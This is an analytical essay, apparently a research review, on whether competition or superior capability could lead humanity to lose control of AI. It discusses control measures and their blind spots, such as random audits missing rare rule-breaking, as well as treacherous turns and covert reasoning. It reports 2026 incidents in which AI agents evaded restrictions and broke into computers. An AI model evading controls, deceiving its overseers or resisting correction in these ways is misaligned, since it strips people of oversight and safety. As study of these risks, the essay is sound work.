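Armies could reach this position through a series of sensible decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will compare AI with human operators on speed and cost, until refusing the better system looks irresponsible. As AI systems take on more, operations become too complex for people to oversee. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, imagines wartime leaders who expect a 10% chance of losing control if they give AI more autonomy,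 but certain defeat if they refuse while their enemy goes ahead. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country may well accept the 10% risk. If both sides accept it and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one side loses control is 19%.

The Production Web is only a story, and it depends on companies adopting whatever is most efficient fairly quickly. One reviewer, who considered Critch's essay among the most important on the subject, objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. Such delays would give governments time to agree on common rules.

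The story also isn't purely about competition, because the companies have goals that nobody chose, as the capability view predicts. Their real objectives are by-products of training that nobody understands. Critch sees the two explanations as complementary and thinks it is arguably necessary both for developers to give every system a strong aversion to pushing people aside and for governments to reduce the competitive pressure.

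### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments in the Production Web try to intervene and fail. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why governments might stop trying. Companies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work to run. AI that replaces human labour ends that need. It also weakens people's influence as voters and buyers, because people who contribute little have less to bargain with and less to spend.

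In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies therefore need people as workers and as customers. If AI does most of the work, employers no longer need most workers, and as wages fall, people have less to spend. Companies then do better by selling to one another or to the few people who own the machines. Anyone can still boycott a company, but it loses little revenue if the people boycotting it have little to spend.

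These figures don't show that people would become poor. Someone owns the AI, and its profits could reach the public through shares or government payments. Interviewer Rob Wiblin raised this objection with David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, in August 2025. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. He expects the average person to do well for some time as goods and services become cheaper. He thinks people will come into conflict with the machine economy only when something basic, such as land or power, runs short.

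But Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't keep a small share of the income forever. That is a real gap in the economic argument, but it matters less for whether people keep control than for whether they live comfortably, since they could live very well on payments from an economy they couldn't redirect.

States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Duvenaud argues that this is why Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries, since countries that educated people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. A government that taxes AI companies and defends itself with AI weapons would need its citizens much less, and Kulveit and colleagues think it would have little incentive to represent them. People might still vote, but whichever party won would face the same pressure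 to keep up with other countries, so it would probably break its promises to keep people in charge.

Duvenaud also told Wiblin that he expects governments to restrict protest. He thinks a state that allowed as much disruption as governments do today would collapse if 30% or 40% of people had no job and could spend all day blocking roads. Governments would also lose one of their current reasons for letting people move freely, which is that people have to get to work.

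The nearest comparison is with states that live on income from oil or minerals. Their governments can pay for police and public services without taxing most citizens heavily, and they tend to be less democratic than governments that depend on taxpayers. Political scientists disagree about how much oil causes this, since some of these states were autocracies before they found oil. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. So a government's need for taxpayers probably gives people some protection, but strong institutions can survive without it, at least for several decades.

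The comparison may also understate the danger, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials and can still face revolt. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who largely agrees with Kulveit and colleagues, thinks they say too little about revolt. He argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people's ability to rebel is one of the main things that restrain governments, and that it steadily disappears as AI takes over.

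Culture has also depended on people, who have written the books and songs and decided which ones to pass on. A belief that stopped its followers from working or raising children would usually die out with them. AI systems could pass ideas to one another without that limit, and people might get more of their entertainment, advice and companionship from AI. Ideas that harm people could then spread without weakening the systems that carry them.

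Losing influence in one of these areas would make it harder to recover in the others. Suppose voters want a law to protect human jobs. AI companies can use their growing profits to lobby against it and to pay for media that portray it as backward. A government that relies on taxes from those companies also has a reason to reject it. Without the law, wages fall further, and its supporters have less money for the next campaign. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could make the loss of influence effectively irreversible.

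Even a world government with no rivals could replace its workers and soldiers with AI, and it would then need its citizens as little as any other government that did so. But it could keep people in work and respect their votes even if this made it less efficient, while a government with rivals would fall behind if it did the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist competitive pressure to lose out eventually to those who don't. Competition is therefore a reason people couldn't reverse the change, but not the only reason it would begin.

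### Selection for AI that is hard to remove

Hendrycks argues that competition would also change what AI systems are like. The argument applies natural selection to AI, using three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: AI systems differ from one another, for example in their goals or their ability to plan.
- Retention: new systems resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt and imitate what already exists.
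- Differential fitness: some kinds of system spread more than others.

Natural selection does not require genes. Web browsers meet its conditions, and Google's Chrome spread so widely that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and later built its Edge browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems already meet these conditions, so the dispute is about which traits would spread.

Hendrycks expects competition to spread unwelcome traits as well as usefulness, including appearing more useful than it really is, acquiring money and influence, and being difficult to switch off. If a company can easily remove one AI but has built its accounts department around another, it is more likely to keep the second when it makes cuts. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" also has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and will sometimes earn more.

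Hendrycks calls these traits selfish in the sense that they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with colleagues, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that they understand less well.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the formal basis of the argument. If copying is exact, the equation reduces to Δz̄ = cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄, where *z* is a trait, *w* is the number of copies a system leaves, and bars mark averages. The average level of a trait rises if systems with more of it leave more copies. Suppose 1% of AI systems are hard to remove, and companies therefore keep or copy them 10% more often than other systems each time they review their software. The ratio of hard-to-remove systems to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1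 with each review, so after *n* reviews it is 1.1ⁿ / 99. Even if nobody wants it to happen, hard-to-remove systems become the majority after 49 reviews, which takes about four years at one review a month.

The same calculation gives the opposite result if companies avoid such systems. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objects that people will copy and recommend AI that pleases them, at least at first, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. He adds that people could give AI systems the kind of contracts that employers use to get good work out of staff. He criticizes Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion without a formal model that included either point.

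Hendrycks partly anticipated the objection about buyers. He counts companies' choices as part of natural selection, not as a check on it, because companies in a competitive market choose whatever keeps them competitive. Cowen's objection is also weaker when buyers can't see a fault, or when the fault pleases them and harms somebody else. For example, a company may be happy with an AI that breaks the law only when nobody will notice. Selection would therefore probably favour some harmful traits, but whether those traits came to dominate would depend on quantities that nobody has measured, like the 10% in the example.

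Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition has already weakened control. Engineers could read the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Later systems learned for themselves, and nobody fully understands how they work. This change reduced people's control somewhat, but it also produced far more capable AI, so researchers without rivals might well have made the same choice.

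Hendrycks's sharpest disagreement with the capability view is over what a careful developer could achieve. On the capability view, reliable training would remove most of the danger. Hendrycks thinks that even if some developers build AI that puts people first, others will build less scrupulous AI that outcompetes it. He accepts that global coordination could prevent this by ending the competition, but says it would take an unprecedented degree of coordination.

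### How much superiority these arguments assume

This argument fails if AI is bad at the job. Suppose that in the insurance example, unchecked mistakes cost each firm that drops review a further 3. These losses have the same effect as the penalty, and both firms keep review. The losses shrink as the AI improves, which could lead both firms to drop review even if they competed no more fiercely than before.

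AI only has to be better than people at the tasks they hand over to it. Power looms could only weave, but they put hand weavers out of business.

People might start to lose influence even before AI can outcompete them on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of people and AI. If such teams win business because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well than purely human work, then economically important work will gradually reflect those values less. That could happen while every company still employs people.

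But the power loom took over only one trade. For humanity to lose control, AI would have to replace people in most of the roles that give them influence, including running companies, governing and fighting wars, which all require strategy. Supporters of the competition view mostly accept that AI would need to be this capable. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to outcompete people in almost all of their roles in society, and Duvenaud criticises economists for refusing to consider machines that can compete with people in every domain. Mowshowitz assumes that AI will be ahead of people in essentially all domains, by a growing margin. Hendrycks goes further and argues for a premise of the capability view, that people could do little to contain a highly intelligent AI because it would anticipate and counter their plans.

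This is a large concession, because on the simplest competition view, people would lose control even to AI that isn't superior to them if competition was strong enough. Most of these accounts begin with such AI but end with AI that is superior to people, so they don't show that the loss would become permanent before then. The cost of going back also depends on how much better the AI is. A country could probably afford to return work to people who cost 5% more than AI, especially if its allies did the same, but this would be far harder if people cost a hundred times as much.

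Supporters answer that an AI can be better than people at a job without overpowering the people who gave it the job. Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI systems to be misaligned, disobey, revolt or collude against people. Organizations use AI because it is capable, and they keep using it because stopping would put them behind their competitors. Better alignment wouldn't help the two insurance firms, for example, because their AI was already trying to do what they wanted.

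The answer is a good reason to treat competition as a separate cause, but not as the only one. Duvenaud told Wiblin that people will most likely go some way towards gradual disempowerment and then fail at alignment, or lose control in a much faster takeover. He put the chance of disaster by 2100 at 70% to 80%, mostly because he counts the replacement of people by more competitive beings as a disaster. He said his estimate would be only 5% or 10% if he thought a flourishing world of such beings was valuable.

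The supporters' answer also assumes that people could lose control of an economy full of obedient AI systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts this. So does Tom Davidson, who argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that these paths to disempowerment still depend on misaligned AI.

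## The view that people can keep control of more capable systems

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic than Christiano or Davidson. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people can keep control of AI far more capable than today's without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, even while companies compete to use it. They consider AI "normal" in the way electricity is, and expect it to transform work over several decades. Amadori and colleagues call the broader group of such views the replacement doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks while states, markets and people's place in them survive.

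### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. More capable AI systems may gain power, and systems with enough power may escape control. Supporters of the capability view expect very capable systems to gain power whatever people do, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. For example, a model that can find flaws in any bank's software is much less dangerous if it has no connection to a bank.

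Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be far ahead of the people who use it. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors with much the same brains because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one of those tools. The fair comparison is therefore between AI acting alone and people working with AI. In chess, a human partner can hardly improve on the engine's choice because fast calculation decides the game, but they expect few important tasks to be like that. They predict, for example, that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

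Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, replied that they were comparing AI with trained people who have good data and tools, and had never claimed anything about biological limits.

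That answers the point about evolution, but it doesn't explain what the people in the team would contribute. If nobody can improve on the AI's forecast, the team does only as well as the AI, and its human members are like a chess player who passes on an engine's moves. They could overrule the AI, but they would have no good reason to. Supporters of the capability view would add that a tool makes people more powerful only while they can judge what it is doing. The essay *Control Inversion* makes a version of this argument, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 435* as the claim that AI systems will absorb power from people instead of granting it.

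Alexander's larger objection is about self-improvement. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself, and will become so capable that any list of things it can't do will be irrelevant. Narayanan answered in a keynote lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that many obstacles are outside the laboratory. A cancer drug that an AI designed overnight would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients. But he and Kapoor concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

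Clinical trials are a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but they are less reassuring about control, because an AI could seize power without making medical advances. It wouldn't have to wait for a trial to break into computers or move money, and a computer can often check whether such an attempt has worked. AI improves fastest at tasks that can be tried and checked this way.

### Controls that don't depend on trust

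Narayanan and Kapoor place little weight on alignment. They don't want a person to approve every decision either, because the reviewer would become a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor would win. This is the problem of the two insurance firms, and here they agree with supporters of the competition view. They disagree about whether firms have anything cheaper to use instead. Their essay borrows many possibilities from engineering and computer security:

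- audits before and during use
- monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unusually
- circuit breakers that stop operations at a set threshold
- access to only the data and tools that a task requires
- designs that make actions reversible
- simpler, more reliable AI that oversees more capable AI

Controls such as random checks can catch frequent mistakes with little staff time, but they often miss rare ones. Suppose an insurer settles 4,000 claims a month with AI and has its staff check 200 of them, chosen at random. If a fault affects 2% of claims, the staff have about a 98% chance of seeing at least one example each month. If it affects one claim in 10,000, their chance is about 2%. Insurers worry mostly about frequent mistakes. Supporters of the capability view worry about an AI that almost always behaves well and breaks the rules only when it matters, which random checks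 would probably miss.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first answer is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. A robot that robbed a shop because someone had asked for paperclips "as quickly as possible" would never be given important work. Their second answer is that a system deliberately hiding its aims is an engineering problem, and that developers have an advantage because they can examine the system's internals and use other AI to help. The first answer works better for systems that make obvious mistakes than for those that behave well until they are given important work, for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give about the clerk and the vault. The second depends on whether developers examine a model's internals and how well they can interpret what they find.

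By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had become less confident that people can keep control of more capable systems. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Then, during tests at leading companies, AI agents got around their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call control of AI agents an unsolved problem. They say they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a system is in general use.

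They stand by much of the rest. They argue that known methods would have prevented the most prominent of the incidents, and that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They now say their optimism depends on more spending on control, legal liability for AI companies and better internal governance.

The incidents don't clearly favour either of the two main views. The agents behaved as the capability view would predict, but the safeguards failed largely because a company hadn't used protections that were already available. Kapoor and Narayanan blame a culture of moving fast and breaking things. Competition may well encourage that culture, although a careless company without competitors could have it too.

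### Time and regulation

On this view, slow adoption would give people time to notice problems and respond. Supporters of the capability view reply that an AI could become dangerous inside the company that built it, before anyone else adopts it. The 2026 incidents make this reply harder to dismiss because they took place during testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to the bottom on safety as an old problem that regulation has solved before. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat companies neglected safety when their workers or customers bore the cost, and lost their reason to do so once regulation made the companies bear it. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been cautious and has done best. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. However, four or five companies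 are not much evidence, and Waymo could afford to be patient because Google's parent company owned it.

In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success pushed its rivals towards feeds chosen by algorithms, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that a car crash is easy to trace to the car's maker, while researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Gradual disempowerment would surely resemble social media, because if a company's AI does its job well and one more department no longer needs people, there has been no accident and nobody has a claim for damages.

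Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect countries to race in the same way, because a country that permits unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no equivalent race for nuclear power. This is a fair point about accidents, but Critch worried that a country with lax rules would enjoy an economic boom and lead others to follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis also excludes military AI, which provides some of the most convincing examples of the competition view.

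Supporters of the capability view also make a simpler objection: regulation usually follows disasters. The United States Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838 but didn't pass an effective one until 1852, after many more boilers had exploded. Lawmakers could learn from these disasters, terrible as they were, because each explosion destroyed only one boat.

Narayanan said in his lecture that a future in which AI owns and runs companies would already be dystopian, whether or not the AI was aligned. Supporters of the competition view agree. Unlike them, he thinks people can refuse this future through politics, though he expects this to be hard and doesn't treat success as guaranteed.

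### Does intelligence help much with long plans?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman question whether AI would have a large advantage over people in long-term planning, the kind of superiority that matters most to the capability view. They argue that greater intelligence helps a great deal with short tasks but much less with plans that take years, because chance and missing information increasingly decide the result. If so, people who use AI for short tasks could compete with an AI that has long-term plans of its own.

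Weather forecasting shows how large gains in accuracy can bring only small gains in foresight. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster whose initial measurements are a thousand times more accurate can predict about 20 days further ahead, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Measurements a million times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 40 days, and extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more accurate. Politics and war may not follow this rule, but they do involve accidents that nobody could foresee.

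Evidence about human leaders supports the same conclusion. Economists who studied more than a million Swedish men, tested at 18 for military service, found that heads of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors. Many other managers had better combinations of ability and other traits but never ran a large company. So intelligence helps people get to the top, but other things matter a lot. However, the differences among these men were tiny compared with the gap between people and AI that supporters of the capability view have in mind.

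The best reply from those who fear superior capability is that a planner doesn't have to predict the distant future. A chess engine can't foresee the fortieth move of a game, but it can find a good move now and calculate again after each reply. Amadori and colleagues describe the feared superiority as one of planning and execution, and a small advantage in execution adds up. Someone with a 60% chance of winning each of 100 equal and independent contests has about a 97% chance of winning most of them.

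I would expect this to matter in trade or cyberattacks, which involve many separate contests.

 It matters less where a single contest decides everything, or where the losing side can change the rules or switch its opponent off.

### Chess with a handicap

Chess can be used to measure how much superior ability is worth, because the stronger side can start with fewer pieces. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating as 2882, reached by Magnus Carlsen, and puts the best engines above 3600. Under the standard formula, the weaker player can expect a share of the points equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)). For a gap of 718, that is about 1.6 points in 100 games. The figure is approximate, because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

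Strong players can beat a superior chess engine if its handicap is large enough. In 2007 the engine Rybka started each of eight games a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and still won the match 5½–2½. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Komodo with a different small advantage in each. He drew three and lost one. But when Komodo played without one of its knights in 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1, although he was rated far below Nakamura.

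A large enough advantage in resources can defeat much greater skill. This applies to AI in one respect, since people still own the power stations, the chips and the armies. But the size of the advantage they need varies. More recent versions of the chess engine Leela, trained to play with a piece missing, have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. Skill counts for more when a system is trained to exploit human weaknesses and when people have little time to think.

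The comparison fails because resources can change hands in ways that chess doesn't allow. Smerdon kept his extra knight as long as he could protect it, and Komodo couldn't earn another one or take control of his pieces. An AI might earn money, steal it, or find people willing to help.

### The conquests of Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and persuaded some of the Aztec Empire's subjects to join him. Within three years the empire had fallen. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, takes these conquests as evidence that a superior AI wouldn't need many resources of its own, because it could capture a few important positions and use a society's own organisation against it.

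Rivalry plays a larger part in the detailed history. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first and then joined him. In 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and killed hundreds of them. Smallpox then struck the city, and Cortés came back to besiege it with tens of thousands of local allies. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, and the losing side had reason to welcome him. Disease had weakened the population there too.

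These cases can be used to support either view. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades without defeating them, so Spanish ships, horses and steel mattered. But the Spaniards had already lost the capital once, and they probably couldn't have taken it without allies. The local powers used the Spaniards against one another, and most of these powers ended up under Spanish rule. If either the Spaniards' advantages or the local rivalries had been missing, the conquest might well have failed.

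The lesson of the Spanish conquests for AI is that a newcomer can gain power through people who think they are using the newcomer. Much else about the conquests doesn't apply to AI. The Spaniards arrived with their own aims and could get reinforcements from across an ocean, whereas companies build AI systems, test them and run them on machines they own. The Spaniards also weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. The famous conquests are also the ones that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with weapons similar to those of the successful conquerors, and only four survived.

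### Employing people who know more

People already depend on experts whose work they can't judge, such as doctors, lawyers and mechanics. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, where the principal hires the agent to do the work. Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson examined nearly 100,000 house sales in the Chicago area, including some by estate agents selling their own homes. The estate agents' homes stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer and sold for 3.7% more than comparable houses. An estate agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 when a client's house sells for another $10,000, and so has a financial reason to recommend a quick sale.

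There is similar evidence from medicine. Erin Johnson and Marit Rehavi found that doctors giving birth were about 10% less likely than other mothers to have a caesarean section. Hospitals' financial incentives affected how often other mothers had the operation, but not how often mothers who were doctors had it.

Experts do take advantage of what they know, but their clients usually lose a few per cent, not everything. Hanson has argued that nothing in this research suggests disaster when agents are much more intelligent than their employers. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research in 2020 and found it less helpful than Hanson did, because its models usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. For example, an estate agent who kept a client's house would go to prison. The evidence therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary institutions, as long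 as those institutions remain stronger than the agent.

People can lose control of an agent when it becomes the stronger party. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how the British East India Company grew from a trading firm into the ruler of much of India after acquiring an army and the right to collect taxes. An agent may also become hard to dismiss because too many people depend on it. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after more than 90% of the staff had threatened to leave. Neither case required superior intelligence. An AI that ran a company's accounts and supply chain could also be difficult to remove because the company would depend on it.

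### What AI in late 2026 shows

AI systems now surpass specialists in parts of mathematics and programming, but companies still choose what those systems work on and what they can access, and have withdrawn models from use. If superior ability in an important field were enough on its own to end human control, people should already be losing control for good. Companies temporarily lost control of some agents in the 2026 incidents, but the harm was relatively small. Skill at programming may get a system into a computer it wasn't meant to reach, but it doesn't by itself bring legal authority or command of an army. People still decide whether a system gets those things, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

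Companies also have practical reasons to hold back from relying on AI agents. In his lecture, Narayanan reported that agents' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it only those tasks, but an agent that might fail at any task 30% of the time is much harder to trust with anything important.

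None of this tests the capability view's main claim, which is about general strategic superiority. A computer can check a proof or run a program, which gives AI systems clear feedback to learn from. Strategy requires a system to anticipate opponents, win allies and conceal its intentions, often for months before it learns whether the plan is working. No system is known to be better than people at all of these skills. The agents in the 2026 incidents could break into computers but left plenty of evidence behind.

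AI systems' present obedience is weak evidence that people will keep control, because a system that would later make what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would also obey at first. Both sides therefore expect companies to be in charge at this stage, but they disagree about what comes next. Kapoor and Narayanan expect misbehaviour to keep appearing while it is still fairly harmless, which would give people time to improve their controls. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, in which case warnings would become rarer as the danger grew.

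Some chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share that concern. They signed a 2026 statement, which Clark reprinted, warning that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it.

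## Whether competition would disempower people whose AI systems obey them

Suppose every AI system did what its owner wanted. The capability view would then give much less reason to expect a loss of control, because even a system far more capable than people would stop when its owner told it to. The competition view predicts that people would lose control anyway, because rivalry would still push owners to stop supervising their systems and keep them from resuming supervision. If that prediction is wrong, competition is dangerous mainly because it spreads badly aligned AI, and there is much less reason to count it as a separate cause.

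Christiano and Critch argued about this in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021.

### Why would an aligned company stop serving its shareholders?

Christiano accepted much of the Production Web story, in which aligned companies would automate fully, trade with one another and produce as efficiently as they could. But he couldn't see where the proceeds went. A steel company that serves its shareholders makes steel to earn money for them, he argued, and if it grows a thousandfold, it has a thousand times as much to pay out. Competition gives it a reason to produce a lot of steel without making it value steel above its shareholders. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned company would work as hard to secure them as the companies in the story work to secure electricity. And an aligned AI chief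 executive that saw disaster coming would warn the board.

Critch replied that by then the board would have given up most of its meetings. At first the AI chief executive reports regularly, and the directors correct it where its decisions differ from what they want. These check-ins slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting check-ins, but the boards never reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors can agree on.

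Christiano said that an AI that keeps its owner happy from one decision to the next while moving further from what the owner really wants is a standard example of misalignment. An aligned AI would be more like a good shop manager who no longer files weekly reports but still hands over the takings when the owner asks for them.

This is partly a dispute about a word, but one reader of the exchange suggested that the practical answer depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, the AI was only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why nobody did. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the developers never solved alignment. Critch's story needs check-ins that take little enough effort for the AI to count as obedient, but still more than the company can spare. That is possible where rivals are very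 close, but it is a narrower case than the story implies.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought that governments would step in before competition disempowered people. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, their leaders would know about the danger in advance, and there are few enough of them to strike a bargain. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

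Critch was less confident. He gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would give up control of their technology as they raced each other, and that humanity would die out as a result this century. He gave a world takeover by a single power about 3% at most. But he didn't condition the 10% on AI being aligned, so we can't infer from it how much of the danger he thought would remain if it were.

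### Do small errors multiply?

Critch also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. He expected research to bring systems closer to perfect alignment without reaching it, and he warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect. One to the millionth power is still one, but 0.9999 to the millionth power is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Multiplying the risk across decisions makes sense when a single error would be fatal. If a company makes a million decisions and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it, the company is almost certain to fail. But most bad decisions don't destroy companies. If 1 in 10,000 decisions is bad but not fatal, the company makes about 100 bad decisions in a million, which would be an excellent record for human managers.

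The number could instead describe drift, with each decision or each new version of the AI keeping 99.99% of the owner's aims. Without correction, almost nothing is left of those aims after a million steps. But if the owner restores the original aims after every thousand steps, the figure never falls below about 90%, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.905. So the aims are almost entirely lost only if owners stop correcting their systems, and Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether they would.

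Competition affects whether errors add up. A million one-step errors in random directions largely cancel out, typically leaving a system about a thousand steps from where it began. If the market rewards every error that favours growth and punishes every error that favours caution, the errors all point the same way and the system ends up a million steps away. Critch didn't put it this way, but this seems a sounder basis for his worry than raising 0.9999 to a large power.

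*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model that gives some support to the idea that alignment can wear away. In the model, people influence which AI systems spread by choosing which ones to fund, deploy and copy. This can establish alignment, but it gradually erodes unless people keep giving aligned systems an advantage. Once AI can sustain its growth without human help, alignment may disappear. Owners who kept choosing obedient systems would be giving them that advantage, so the model's warning applies if owners stop doing so or if their choice no longer makes a difference.

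### How competition and bad alignment work together

Christiano gave competition an important role in *What failure looks like*, his 2019 account of how things could go wrong with AI.

In the first half of that account, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that people can measure. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them, and a system that tries huge numbers of strategies will find both kinds. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use their profits to change something, their advisers only persuade them that it has changed. People notice problems and choose better measures for a while, until doing so becomes too complicated without AI. Some countries slow their adoption of AI and quickly fall behind economically and militarily. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong,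 because they really are getting richer.

The second half of Christiano's account is more violent. A system that seeks influence would score well in training, since doing good work is a sensible way to get it. Such systems do useful work for years. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster leaves people too weak to recover from a widespread failure, and many systems stop cooperating at about the same time. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

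Competition makes countries that slow down lose ground, and the systems they are competing to use would turn out so badly for them because those systems are badly aligned. Critch's story includes both problems. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, judged that the story would stop being very plausible if people fixed either one, and Critch agreed. If fixing either problem would have kept people in control, we can't identify the main cause by asking what would have happened without one of them.

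People might lose control slowly even without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI with no rivals, whose ultimate goal is to protect people's welfare as they intended, could rationally weaken their power to overrule it, because losing that power hardly lowers their measured welfare. This AI is not obedient in the ordinary sense, so the argument challenges the view that giving an AI benevolent goals is enough to keep people in control.

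### How much it costs to keep people in charge

Critch feared that companies whose only purpose was to accumulate more would outgrow those that spent something on human ends. Christiano answered that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if people saved 99% of their income on average and one person saved 95%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

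The actual loss is smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to savings, a person's share of it is multiplied by G^(s/S − 1), where *G* is the factor by which the economy grows, *s* is the person's savings rate and *S* is the average rate. With Christiano's numbers this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, so the person loses roughly a third of their share. The share would halve only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from savers to spenders, and that wars redistribute wealth much faster.

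A company that gives 4% more of its income to its shareholders can still act as quickly as its rivals, but one whose AI must wait for a human decision may miss opportunities every day. Suppose the company that waits grows by 20% a year and a rival that doesn't wait grows by 25%. Each year, the slower company's wealth falls by 4% relative to its rival's (1.20 / 1.25 = 0.96), so its relative wealth halves in about 17 years.

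The result depends heavily on the cost of supervision. The table shows the supervised company's wealth as a percentage of its rival's, if they start with equal wealth and the rival's always grows by 25% a year. After 41 years, the rival's wealth has grown more than 9,000-fold.

| Cost of supervision | After 17 years | After 41 years |
|---|---|---|
| One delay of three months, then equal growth | 95% | 95% |
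| Growth of 24% a year | 87% | 72% |
| Growth of 20% a year | 50% | 19% |

Even in the last case, after 17 years the supervised company is 22 times richer than when it started. Its owners could live very comfortably. But they would be in trouble if the rival could use its larger fortune to buy the suppliers, win a lawsuit or fight a war.

The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects supervision to cause something more like a one-time delay. In a debate about Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, he argued that an aligned AI could compete on its owners' behalf exactly as an AI without owners would, and consult them only about how to use what it gained. Keeping the owners alive would cost little, since feeding everyone takes around 1% of the world's output today and that share would fall as the economy grew.

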